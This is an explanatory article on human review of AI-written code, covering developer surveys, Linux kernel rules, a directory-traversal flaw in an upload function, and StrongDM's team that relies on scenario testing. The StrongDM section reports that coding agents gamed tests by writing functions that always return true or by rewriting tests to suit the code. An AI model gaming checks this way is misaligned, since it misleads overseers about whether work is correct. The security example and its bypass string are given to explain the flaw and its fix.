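# Can programmers audit code written by AI? Human review, skill and responsibility

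## How code written by language models is checked

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs. A programmer describes in ordinary language what the software should do, the model produces the code, and someone is then supposed to check it. Programmers have read one another's work in an organised way since the 1970s. The newer difficulty is that the person checking the code may not have written any of it, and in some cases could not have written it.

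People disagree about how to check generated code. Some hold that programmers must read and understand it. Others think programmers should judge the software by what it does, without reading the code. Still others want the code to be written so that its reviewer can understand it, or a reviewer to be chosen who can. Each position assumes something about what human reviewers can do, which depends on what they know and when in the process they do the checking.

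A *coding assistant* is a tool built on a language model that writes or changes code at a programmer's request. A *coding agent* is a coding assistant that carries out many steps by itself, such as running commands and editing several files. By late 2026, agents are an ordinary working tool. JetBrains, a company that sells programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Between May and July, 90% of them used agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. Other estimates are lower. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 59% of respondents used agents at work in April, up from 31% in 2025, though its 1,100 respondents included students, academics and executives.

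A *pull request* is a set of changes to a program that their author submits for approval. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with a coding agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The figures come from GitHub, which sells a coding agent, and they don't measure how good the drafts were or how many of them a person read.

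Few users trust the output without checking it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of about 14,300 respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

### From request to merge

Suppose a programmer at a small company opens the *codebase*, the full set of source files for the company's website, and asks a language model to add a page where customers can upload files.

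A simple coding assistant proposes a function, perhaps twenty lines long, in the programmer's text editor, and the programmer accepts, edits or discards it. The code is short and on the screen when the programmer decides.

An agent given the same request may work alone for minutes or hours. It reads the existing files, writes the upload function, changes the pages that link to it, runs the site, and revises the code when an error appears. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents when they step in. The respondents were volunteers and paid panel members describing their own habits, so the percentages are rough. Of these users, 59% do a task themselves instead of giving it to an agent when that would be faster or easier, and 51% do so when they want to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill. While the agent runs, 57%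 watch its output and interrupt when needed. Their most common reason is that the agent has misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). About half step in because it has changed more than they requested.

Agents do more than write code. To build the upload page, an agent might install a software package, read a file of passwords or run a command that deletes old data. Many agents pause before such a step until the programmer allows it, a decision called *action approval*. Wu and colleagues treat it as a separate check from reading code, which makes sense because a command that wipes a customer database may leave no trace in the finished program for a reviewer to find. In their survey, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions.

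When the agent finishes, the programmer can inspect the *diff*, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. A diff is convenient because it is much shorter than the codebase, but it leaves out unchanged code, including code elsewhere that may depend on the changed lines. Just over half of the respondents (56%) reported inspecting diffs.

The next check uses *tests*, small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test for the upload page might send it a photograph and confirm that the photograph arrives intact. Most teams have a server that runs all their tests automatically on every proposed change. A failed test gives the programmer a specific fault to investigate, but a pass shows only that the code handled the inputs somebody thought to test.

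The programmer or the agent then opens a pull request, where other people can read the diff, comment on it, demand changes, and approve or refuse it. Reading and judging a change before it is accepted is called *code review*, whether a person or a tool does it. After approval, someone *merges* the change, making it part of the shared codebase, and it then goes out to customers. A team can remove a merged change because the system that stores the code keeps every earlier version, but the team cannot always undo what the code did in the meantime.

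In a team, a second person traditionally reads the code when a pull request is opened. Only 21% of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed said they relied on another developer to check agent-written code, and 12% said they relied on another AI tool. About a third of the sample were freelance or independent developers, many of whom may have had no colleague to ask. Even so, the programmer who prompted the agent is probably the only person who reads many of these changes.

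### Code review before language models

Most of the methods for checking this code are older than language models. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces them to 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM introduced formal inspections. A small team with fixed roles studied the code in advance, then met under a trained moderator to go through it and record each defect. The coder repaired the defects, and the work could not move on until someone had verified every repair. Fagan reported that inspections caught most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%.

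That figure is a flattering baseline because it is the top of a range, was reported by the method's inventor, and comes from a slow procedure that hardly anyone follows today. Some of that slowness did not help. Later researchers found that reviewers spotted most defects while preparing alone, and that inspections with and without a meeting did not differ significantly in the defects they caught. Volunteers around the world working on projects such as the Linux operating system never held such meetings. They posted their changes to a mailing list and argued about them by email. GitHub, launched in 2008, made the pull request the usual form of review, and teams began to run automatic tests before anyone reviewed the code, which left reviewers free to think about design.

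According to Wu and colleagues, a 2013 study by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that code reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes they were reviewing. Their colleagues had written those changes by hand and normally knew why each line was there, so a confused reviewer could ask them. When an agent has written the code, the person who opened the pull request may be as confused as the reviewer. Either of them can ask a model for an explanation, but that explanation also has to be checked. In the 2026 survey, 59% of respondents rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, the highest share for any of the ten supervision tasks.

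### Four abilities, three kinds of skill

*Audit* can mean the whole task of oversight, which involves four abilities. A person may have some of these abilities without the others.

Understanding code means knowing what it does, including on inputs that nobody has tried yet. People can find a fault without being able to read code, for example when a page crashes, and they can miss one even if they follow every line. Correcting a fault means changing the code so that the fault goes away and nothing else breaks. A programmer using an agent can describe the problem and ask for another attempt, but must then be able to tell whether the second attempt is better than the first.

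The last ability is answering for the result, which means explaining the code to a customer or a court and bearing the consequences if it fails. An employer can assign this responsibility to anyone, whether or not that person has the other three abilities. Many programmers seem to feel this gap between responsibility and ability. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they sometimes let an agent's code through without fully understanding it because a rewrite would take too much time, and 46% feared having to answer for code that they only partly understood or no longer regarded as their own.

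How well a person can do these things depends on *proficiency*, which includes at least three kinds of knowledge. Knowing the programming language means knowing what the symbols do. Knowing a domain, such as security, medical devices or tax, means knowing what tends to go wrong in that type of software. Knowing the particular codebase means knowing what the other files do and which of them rely on the changed lines. A programmer with ten years of experience in the programming language Python may be a beginner in cryptography, and is certainly a beginner in the codebase on the first day of a new job.

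Programmers use AI in both familiar and unfamiliar areas. Generating code in familiar areas is the most common use in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), at 67%. But 54% of the agent users surveyed by Wu and colleagues also use agents to explore unfamiliar codebases or technologies, where they are least able to check the result.

### The upload function

In January 2026, *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, included a function that ChatGPT had written to let users upload files to a website. The function works correctly, but it also lets an attacker save files outside the intended folder, overwrite other files and upload harmful programs. The model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a current model may well write something safer from the same request. When it doesn't, the reviewer still has to find security flaws in code that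 works.

Stripped to its core, an insecure upload function in Python can be as short as this:

```python
name = uploaded_file.filename
uploaded_file.save("uploads/" + name)
```

The first line takes the name that came with the file, and the second saves the file under that name in a folder called `uploads`. If a customer sends `holiday.jpg`, the site stores it as `uploads/holiday.jpg`. An ordinary test sends a photograph, checks that it was saved there, and passes.

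Now suppose the name is `../settings.py`. The site saves the file to `uploads/../settings.py`. Two dots in a file path mean "the folder above", so this is `settings.py` in the site's main folder. If the site has permission to write there, the upload replaces its settings with whatever the attacker put in the file. Security specialists call this *directory traversal*. A programmer who tests the page by hand is unlikely to find the problem, because a web browser normally sends only the plain name of a file. An attacker skips the browser and writes the message to the site directly.

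A beginner who knows a little Python can read both lines. To see the problem, the beginner would also need to know that a stranger can choose the name freely and that two dots lead out of the folder. Neither fact appears in the code, and the beginner would not learn the first by studying more Python.

An experienced programmer may well notice that if two customers each upload a file called `invoice.pdf`, the second file overwrites the first. This can happen without an attacker, and noticing it takes no security training, only the habit of asking what happens the second time. The same programmer has typed `..` thousands of times to move up a directory, and may still not realize that an uploaded file's name could contain it. Glas and colleagues hold that experienced developers are generally more aware of security risks in generated code, but that they too trust it too much and overestimate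 their ability to catch its mistakes. Experiments on finding faults can settle how well developers catch mistakes better than interviews can.

A security specialist would first ask which values an outsider controls, and the file name is an obvious one. The specialist would also ask which file types are allowed, since on some servers an attacker can upload a small program and make the server run it by opening its web address. But a reviewer can't tell from two lines of code how serious these problems are. Some web frameworks (ready-made foundations for building sites) remove the folder part of a file name before the programmer's code receives it, but others don't. Whether the server would run a program stored in `uploads` depends on its configuration. The person most likely to know these things is whoever has looked after the site for years, but that person may know little about security,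 so in many companies it would take two people to explain fully what is wrong with this function.

Earlier models were known to write code that was easy to read but had serious hidden security flaws. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, ran automatic checking tools on more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The generated code was generally simpler and more repetitive than the human code, and the tools flagged more high-risk security weaknesses in it. The models they tested are now well out of date, so their counts are no guide to current ones, but reviewers still cannot assume that a function is safe because it looks simple.

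A programmer who finds the fault may still repair it badly. The obvious repair, deleting `../` wherever it occurs in the file name, fails because an attacker can send `....//settings.py`, which becomes `../settings.py` once the `../` in the middle is deleted. It is safer to store the file under a random name instead of the customer's, accept only listed file types and keep the folder where the server will not run anything. The programmer should also add a test with a hostile file name, which only someone who already understands the fault would think of writing.

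Glas and colleagues insist that humans must remain accountable, because the tools do not assume responsibility for security flaws. They also report that in many organisations it is unclear who is responsible for reviewing or auditing generated code. The small company might merge the function unchanged after the programmer looks at the diff, the test passes and a colleague approves the pull request. If an attacker later replaces the settings file, the programmer and the colleague can each point to a check that somebody carried out.

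## The case that programmers must understand the code and answer for it

One way to prevent what happened at the small company is a strict rule that programmers may submit only code they can explain, and must answer for it afterwards. The programmer would then have had to explain why it was safe to save a file under a name that a stranger had chosen. Without a good explanation, they could not have submitted the upload function, even though it passed its test.

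Robles, Gonzalez-Barahona, Treude and Kula (2024) defend a version of this view in *The Role of Code Proficiency in the Era of Generative AI*. They contrast two ways of working with a language model. In the *black-box* approach, an engineer describes the software in ordinary language, tries the result, and rewords the request until the software behaves as intended. They compare this to golf, where each shot lands closer to the hole. Source code may exist along the way, but the engineer never looks at it. In the *white-box* approach, the model also writes code, but the engineer reads it, changes it where needed and is expected to understand how it works.

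They expect most real work to fall between these extremes and accept that the black-box approach suits some situations, but they think the white-box approach will usually be better. Their position paper contains arguments and a little data but no experiment. One of its reasons for reading the code is that models invent things and write bugs, and this reason has weakened as models have improved since the paper appeared in 2024. The other reasons would apply even to a very good model.

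### Software keeps changing

The main argument is about maintenance. Programmers seldom write a program and leave it alone, because users want new features, other software that the program relies on changes, and bugs turn up. Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona, citing a 2001 handbook, say this later work takes at least 80% of the effort in a successful project.

They also counted lines of code in four open-source projects. Over the history of the image editor GIMP, programmers had added about 2.7 million lines and removed about 1.7 million, which left just over a million in 2024. Wine, which runs Windows programs on other operating systems, had 4.8 million lines, and more than half dated from 2018 or later. That share ranged from 22% to 71% across the four projects.

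These counts are good evidence that somebody will have to change today's code later. They don't show that this person must be able to read it, because a supporter of the black-box approach would give the next change to an agent too. Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona answer that it is often hard even to say what should change without seeing the source. Suppose customers complain that their invoices are disappearing from the upload page. A programmer who reads the function can see that a second `invoice.pdf` replaces the first and ask for unique file names. Someone who knows only the website can report that files disappear and hope the agent finds out why.

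A current agent probably would find out why, at least in a function this short. The argument is more persuasive when the symptom points to the wrong cause. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits describes such a case. The engineer had written Vendetect, a tool that looks for code copied from one project into another. It crashed for one user, who asked the language model Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory. It submitted a pull request that rewrote the function, and the crash disappeared.

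The engineer, who had to review the pull request, found that the tool's output was now empty and that tests were failing. The original function had been safe, because the data it handled would never make it call itself more than a few times. The real cause of the original problem was that the user's project contained two files whose names differed only in a capital letter, which a Mac treats as the same name by default. Git, the program that stores the versions of a codebase, had reported an error, which Vendetect had passed on correctly.

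A black-box check would have been enough to reject this pull request, since the tests failed and the tool visibly did nothing. Finding the right repair was harder because it took someone who knew why the function looked as it did, and even that person, who had written it months earlier, at first found Claude's explanation plausible. This is one anecdote about a model that is no longer current, from a company whose business is checking code. Still, it fits the maintenance argument well, because whoever repaired the code needed to know what it was for and what data it would receive, and could not learn all of that from the function itself.

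### Responsibility, security and the law

Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona compare software to a contract. Programs determine who gets a loan payment on time or whose hospital appointment is cancelled, and nobody would want to sign a contract that no one could read. They concede that errors are inevitable, but they think it matters whether someone checked the code and missed an error or nobody checked it.

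The comparison with contracts supports a narrower conclusion than its authors may want. As they note, people often sign contracts they don't understand and rely on lawyers to understand the legal language. This is tolerable because a competent person has read the contract and can be blamed for bad advice. By analogy, somebody competent should understand the software, but that person need not be the programmer who asked for it.

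Security is a more direct reason to understand the code. An auditor who can read the source can look for weaknesses nobody has yet exploited, such as the one in the upload function. Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona add that the code must be understandable as well as available. A security specialist could inspect the raw instructions a processor runs, but few companies would pay for the time.

Their legal argument is that no one can certify software without seeing its code. For safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, the rules usually require detailed inspection, which excludes a purely black-box method whatever its merits. They also want people to read the code for bias against particular groups, but reading is less useful here than they suggest. A reader can see that a lending program uses the applicant's postcode, but whether this disadvantages an ethnic group depends on who lives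 where, and the best way to find out is to run the program on real applications and compare the decisions.

The authors also think that visible code encourages creativity and lets strangers build on one another's work. They propose that models suit the difficulty of their code to the reader, much as a language teacher would, because access to code is of little use to someone who cannot follow it.

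### The comparison with compilers

People who think that programmers will soon stop reading code often compare language models to compilers. A *compiler* is a program that translates source code, in a language such as C, into the elementary instructions that a processor runs. Programmers used to write those instructions by hand in *assembly language*, and when compilers arrived, many of them distrusted the translations and checked them. Hardly anyone does that now, and perhaps reading a language model's output will come to seem just as old-fashioned.

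Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona reply that people understand in far more detail how compilers produce their output than how language models do. They also point to the gap between input and output. A C program describes the same computation as the instructions compiled from it, but a request for "a page where customers can upload files" leaves most of the computation undecided, including who may upload, how large a file may be, and what should happen when two files have the same name. The model has to make these decisions, and the programmer may never realize they were needed.

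A compiler may change how a program runs but must not change what it does, a rule Trail of Bits calls semantic preservation. If a compiler breaks this rule, a programmer can cite the language's definition and report a bug. Prompts have no such definition. If a programmer asks a model to "add error handling to this function", it might catch errors, check the inputs, return an error code or write a log, and none of these would be a mistranslation.

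A precise prompt does not entirely solve the problem. Trail of Bits asked three models to translate this C function, which adds one to a whole number, into Python:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three gave the same answer:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

The two functions return the same result for almost every number. But the largest `int` in C is 2,147,483,647 on most machines, and C does not define what happens when a program adds one to it. The result might wrap round to a negative number, or the program might crash. Python returns the next number. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, and their successors may be better at pointing out the difference. But no model can work out from the function alone whether the original programmer knew that `n` would always be small or relied on how one particular compiler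 behaved.

Trail of Bits strongly emphasizes that a model can return different code for the same prompt. This seems less important than the lack of a specification. A model that always returned the same upload function would still have guessed what to do with the second `invoice.pdf`, and it would make the same bad guess every time.

Compilers provide some support for this reply. Code that handles secret keys should take the same time to run whatever the key is, since otherwise an attacker can learn the key by timing it. Most programming languages have no way to specify this, so compilers did not reliably preserve it, and until recently cryptographers had to write such code in assembly language. Programmers came to trust compilers for everything the language specified, while specialists kept writing assembly by hand when they needed something it didn't specify. The case for reading generated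 code would be much weaker if people could specify everything they wanted from a program, but for most programs nobody has written such a specification.

### The view as a rule

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, accepts the comparison between AI and compilers but still thinks programmers must understand their code. In October 2026, the developer Laurent Pinchart argued that Linux needed clear expectations about the use of AI. Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers and write in assembly language, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Torvalds cared whether contributors understood what they submitted, whatever tools they had used.

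The people who work on the Linux *kernel*, the central part of the operating system, have turned this attitude into written rules. Contributors send their changes, known as *patches*, to maintainers, who each look after a part of the code. The kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when a tool has created a meaningful amount of a patch. Contributors are expected "to understand and to be able to defend everything you submit". Those who can't should not submit the patch, and if they do, a maintainer may reject it without a detailed review. Spelling corrections, automatic completion of names and mechanical reformatting are exempt.

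Under the same guidelines, contributors should be open about where the content came from. They can name the tools, identify the parts that a tool affected and explain how they tested the result. If most of the code came from a few prompts, they should include the prompts; if it came from a longer session, they should summarise the session. Maintainers may treat the patch like any other, demand extra tests, ask for an explanation that shows the contributor understands the code, or reject it outright.

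Every patch to the Linux kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, state plainly what it could not test, and leave it to a person to send the report.

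So the signature concerns the origin of the code, and the duty to understand it comes from the other set of guidelines. Neither duty is easy to check. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, reported that many developers worried about the copyright status of generated code, since someone might later claim to own part of it. A contributor who signs the certificate usually can't trace what the model was trained on. Maintainers can find out whether a contributor understands the code only by asking.

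The project's experience with disclosure suggests that many contributors don't follow rules that no one enforces. Until autumn 2026, patches written with a language model were supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" tag. Linux Stans reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, had the tag. At a meeting of maintainers in Prague on 8 October, one guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Some had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their use, partly because they feared a backlash. The maintainers agreed to abandon the tag, and by early November the Linux kernel documentation no longer included instructions for it.

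Linux maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but they now want this information in the *cover letter*, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of in the permanent record of the code. Some news reports, such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), gave the impression that contributors no longer had to declare anything. But Pinchart (2026) had pointed out on the project's mailing list in July that the guidelines on generated content asked for disclosure independently of the tag, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that those guidelines would stay as they were.

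*Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on the programmer's blog LPAR, objects that when serious defects appear, it will be hard to tell whether generated code introduced them. The complaint is fair, although a record that probably missed most of the generated code was not much use for this either. Without a reliable record, the project will struggle to learn whether requiring programmers to understand their code keeps bad generated code out.

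According to *New Linux Kernel Rules Put the Onus on Humans*, the developers of NetBSD, another operating system, have banned AI-generated code, while those of Mesa, a collection of graphics software, allow it but insist that contributors understand what they submit. A ban spares maintainers from judging whether contributors understand their code, but it depends on contributors admitting that they used AI. The Linux project could not get them to do that even when using AI was usually acceptable.

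Formal policies on AI are still unusual. Hora and Robbes found them in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects that they examined, as cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Of those policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, 74% required some human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

In January 2026, during an earlier argument about the Linux rules, Torvalds said that documentation would never stop people from submitting careless AI output, because such people do not label their patches. The rule that contributors must understand their code has the same problem. Conscientious contributors would mostly have read their code anyway, and careless ones are unlikely to hold back a patch because they do not understand it. The rule is probably more useful to maintainers, who can use it to reject a patch without first proving that the code is wrong.

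### What it costs when the submitter cannot explain

Maintainers want such a rule because somebody has to understand the code. If the submitter doesn't, the reviewer must either work it out or review the code without understanding it. Rahman and colleagues call this unfinished work *reviewability debt*. A pull request carries it when it looks finished but its submitter has left open its purpose, its scope, whether anyone has properly checked it, or who will maintain it.

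They surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had experience of code review. Most had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they believed AI had largely written. Few rejected such contributions on principle, but only 19% said they applied the same entry criteria regardless of author. Before starting a detailed review, 67% wanted the automatic tests to pass and 57% wanted a clear description. Evidence that a known person would maintain the code mattered to 42%.

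One respondent wanted a person to be responsible for the code: "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output." Another complained about contributors who save themselves ten minutes and take up an hour of the reviewer's time.

The survey also asked how likely people were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its tests. The biggest difference concerned *refactoring*, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Among respondents, 52% said they would probably accept a human-written refactoring, but only 20% said the same of an AI-generated one. This makes sense because tests rarely cover everything a program does, and the reliability of a claim that nothing has changed depends heavily on how well the person making it knows the code. The true difference may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically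 about additional *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

These standards are self-reported, and busy reviewers may be less strict in practice. It is also unclear how a reviewer can tell whether a submitter understands the code. When respondents suspected that a newcomer had sent in AI output without much thought, 56% said they would ask the newcomer to demonstrate understanding before they reviewed it, and 82% said a professional response to initial feedback impressed them. Rahman and colleagues think such a response is hard to give without understanding the change. That was surely true a few years ago, but a contributor can now paste the reviewer's question into a chatbot and send back a fluent answer, just as a model can write the pull request description. A live conversation would be a better test, but volunteers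 spread across many time zones seldom have time for one.

Often there is no separate reviewer to do the questioning. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed public projects on GitHub and found that for 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 22%. They warn that whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. Either way, for a large share of agent-written code, probably nobody understands the change if that developer does not.

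### Blame without control

A project can make someone responsible for code just by requiring their name on it, but it is less clear what this achieves if that person did not understand the code.

Sasha Levin, an Nvidia engineer and kernel maintainer, submitted a patch without disclosing that a language model had written all of it, including the description. Tom's Hardware reports that the code worked but slowed the system down, which reviewers and testers missed. Other developers objected to people putting their names on complex code they had not written. Torvalds admitted that the patch had not had a proper review, partly because nobody had labelled it as AI-generated. The fault got through even though a named and highly qualified person was accountable for the patch from the start.

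The case shows that signing a patch is not the same as checking it. Reviewers may even have looked less closely at this patch than they would have at a stranger's, because Levin was a trusted maintainer. But one case cannot show that Levin's understanding was at fault, and kernel developers have also slowed the system down with hand-written patches.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for something that can go wrong when institutions rely on this kind of responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. The programmer who merged the upload function might be in this position. An employer who expects staff to approve thousands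 of generated lines a day, then blames and dismisses one programmer when an attacker gets in, does very little to improve security.

Supporters of the rule reasonably reply that people who know they will have to answer for code have a reason to refuse what they cannot explain, before any harm occurs. A tool has no job or reputation to lose when software fails. On this view, the company in the example misused the rule by demanding the signature without accepting that people would sometimes refuse to give it.

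The reply depends on programmers being able to refuse. Linux contributors usually can, because the guidelines tell them to hold back code they can't defend, and an unsent patch does little immediate harm. Refusing is harder for an employee with a deadline. Among the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed, letting half-understood code through for lack of time was about as common as the fear of having to answer for it, so fear of blame may not be enough to prevent this. To give the rule a fair chance, an employer would have to allow time for reading code and accept that some finished work will be thrown away.

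It also depends on people knowing when they don't understand. A recent example involves an expert, Torvalds himself. In October 2026, he posted patches meant to relieve a bottleneck that arises when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot, Claude Code wrote the implementation and the tests and reviewed the code under his direction, and Torvalds ran the speed measurements himself. Other developers then found a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when operations run in an unlucky order. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had already worked on the bottleneck.

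Few people know the kernel better than Torvalds, and nothing suggests he thought he was submitting code he couldn't defend. The fault came to light because several other people could read the code and had reason to look. A beginner at a small company has no such colleagues, and could sign for the upload function in good faith without realizing there was any reason to refuse.

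## The case for checking what software does instead of reading it

If programmers must be able to explain every line they submit, someone needs time to read every line, and critics of that rule think there is no longer enough time. Models write code faster every year while people's reading speed stays the same, so the share of code that anyone reads carefully is bound to fall. These critics would rather have people specify what the software should do, check that it does it, and save careful reading for changes that could cause serious harm.

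In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that letting agents write code while a person still has to approve every change is a dead end. Even before agents existed, developers at large organisations spent 10–15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waited more than a day for a useful comment. If the same people now submit more code, either the queue grows or the reviewers hurry. Monperrus expects them to hurry, approving code that looks right and passes its tests because proper scrutiny would take more effort than anyone can spare, which leaves the company paying for reviews that find very little.

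Monperrus also doubts that review ever found as many faults as its reputation suggests. In Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of review at Microsoft, most comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about what the code was for. A 2015 paper, also about Microsoft, is titled *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*.

These studies are awkward evidence for getting rid of human readers, because they also found that review was valuable for spreading knowledge of the code through the team, a benefit that is lost when nobody reads it. Monperrus replies that an agent can write an explanation of every change as it merges, but concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and would need pair programming and mentoring to make up for them. People also have less reason to read those explanations if they don't have to approve the changes.

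Monperrus proposes replacing the human reviewer with automatic tests, security scans and a second agent that reads the first agent's code. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architectural choices, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Ordinary features, bug fixes, refactorings and updates to outside packages would go through without human approval. This is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

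### A team that does not read its code

Under that proposal, a machine still reads the code. A team at StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, instead relies mainly on watching the software run, and its rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, set up the team with two colleagues in July 2025 and described the method the following February in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*.

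People first write a specification of what the software is for and how it should behave. They also prepare *scenarios*, each of which follows a user through a whole task. In a scenario for the upload page, a customer might send an invoice, log out and open it again the next day. Agents then write, run and revise the code without anyone steering them.

At first the team relied on ordinary tests, but the agents found ways around them. To make a test pass, an agent can write a function that always returns "true", or rewrite the test to suit the code. The team therefore keeps many of its test scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents can't see them.

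The team's software works with products such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive, whose owners limit how often a program may call them and may treat thousands of rapid requests as abuse. So the team had agents build imitations of six of these products, which copy their behaviour down to the unusual cases. It can now run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

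A language model then judges the results. Much of StrongDM's software contains language models and may behave differently from one run to the next, so a plain pass or fail does not suit it. Instead, the team estimates what fraction of the runs would probably satisfy the user, a figure it calls *satisfaction*, and the agents keep revising the code. According to StrongDM, people state the intent and make corrections at the level of the whole system.

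This method would probably catch one of the two faults in the upload function. If many imaginary customers use the same site, two of them will eventually send a file called `invoice.pdf`, and one will come back to find the wrong invoice, even if nobody predicted the clash. The fault involving `../settings.py` is harder to catch, because a run will include a file with that name only if a person or an agent thinks to act as an attacker. A human reader needs the same idea, so reading has no clear advantage here.

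The satisfaction score is a weaker part of the method because it counts all failures equally. If 999 of 1,000 scenarios go well and in the other a stranger replaces the site's settings, satisfaction is 99.9%, the same as if one customer had disliked the colour of a button. A team could treat some failures as unacceptable however rare, but McCarthy does not describe such a rule, and does not give a passing score or a count of faults found after release.

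Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger outside the team, saw the system working in a demonstration before McCarthy's account appeared, though a demonstration is poor evidence of how often the software fails. Willison linked the system to what the writer Dan Shapiro calls the "Dark Factory", after factories that robots can run with the lights off. The system is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, or roughly $250,000 over a working year, which is enough to hire another person to read code.

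### How much more code there is

The argument from volume holds only if people are producing far more code than before and human work later in the process is delaying its release. The fullest evidence on both points comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools. Autocomplete, widely available from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Agents that work alongside the developer in real time arrived in early 2025, followed a few months later by agents that work on a task independently and return a finished pull request.

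The three economists combined public records from GitHub with confidential Microsoft data on who used its Copilot tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how much each one's output changed from its earlier average. They went back a year because a developer active at the same time might have been using AI privately. They preferred the figures for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption because people experiment heavily with a new tool at first.

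Each percentage in the table is the increase Demirer and colleagues estimated for one kind of tool. The last column shows the total of these increases as a multiple of the developer's output before AI. A *commit* is a set of changes that a developer saves with a short description, and a *release* is a packaged version for people to use.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone | All three |
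|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | 1.3 times |

The agents that work alone have no figure for releases because they could not publish one themselves.

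How much this adds to reviewers' work depends on whether review time grows with the number of pull requests or the number of lines. Suppose a developer used to spend 10% of the week on review. If review takes 2.5 times as long because there are 2.5 times as many pull requests, it now takes 25% of the week. If it grows with the number of lines, it takes 173%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, because agents tend to write longer code than people do, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, and some of those lines need little attention.

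The table also overstates the growth in total code, because it averages percentages over individuals. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined total rises only 11%. The least active quarter of developers did gain the most, making 217% more commits of their own with agents working alongside them, compared with 62% more for the most active quarter.

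People may also adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool seem to increase their output. To gauge this effect, the economists applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool that does not use AI. Developers who adopted Docker eventually made about 23% more commits. Even if timing explained all of that increase, most of the 109% increase for agents would remain.

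The result for releases is less certain. Users of Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimates for the other agents were close to zero. The economists can't tell whether Claude Code was the better tool or attracted more capable developers. The sample excludes private projects and developers who adopted their tools after 2025. Among early users of Claude Code, commits rose sharply after a stronger model appeared in November 2025, so the figures for today's agents are probably different.

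Most of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 happens before code review. Lines of code rose 17-fold but files less than fourfold, and a developer changes files before opening a pull request. Fitting pieces of code together, deciding what belongs in a change and throwing away failed attempts also take effort. Review could explain only the part of the drop that comes after developers open their pull requests, where output falls from 2.5 times its old level to 1.3 times. Demirer and colleagues did not measure how long those requests waited.

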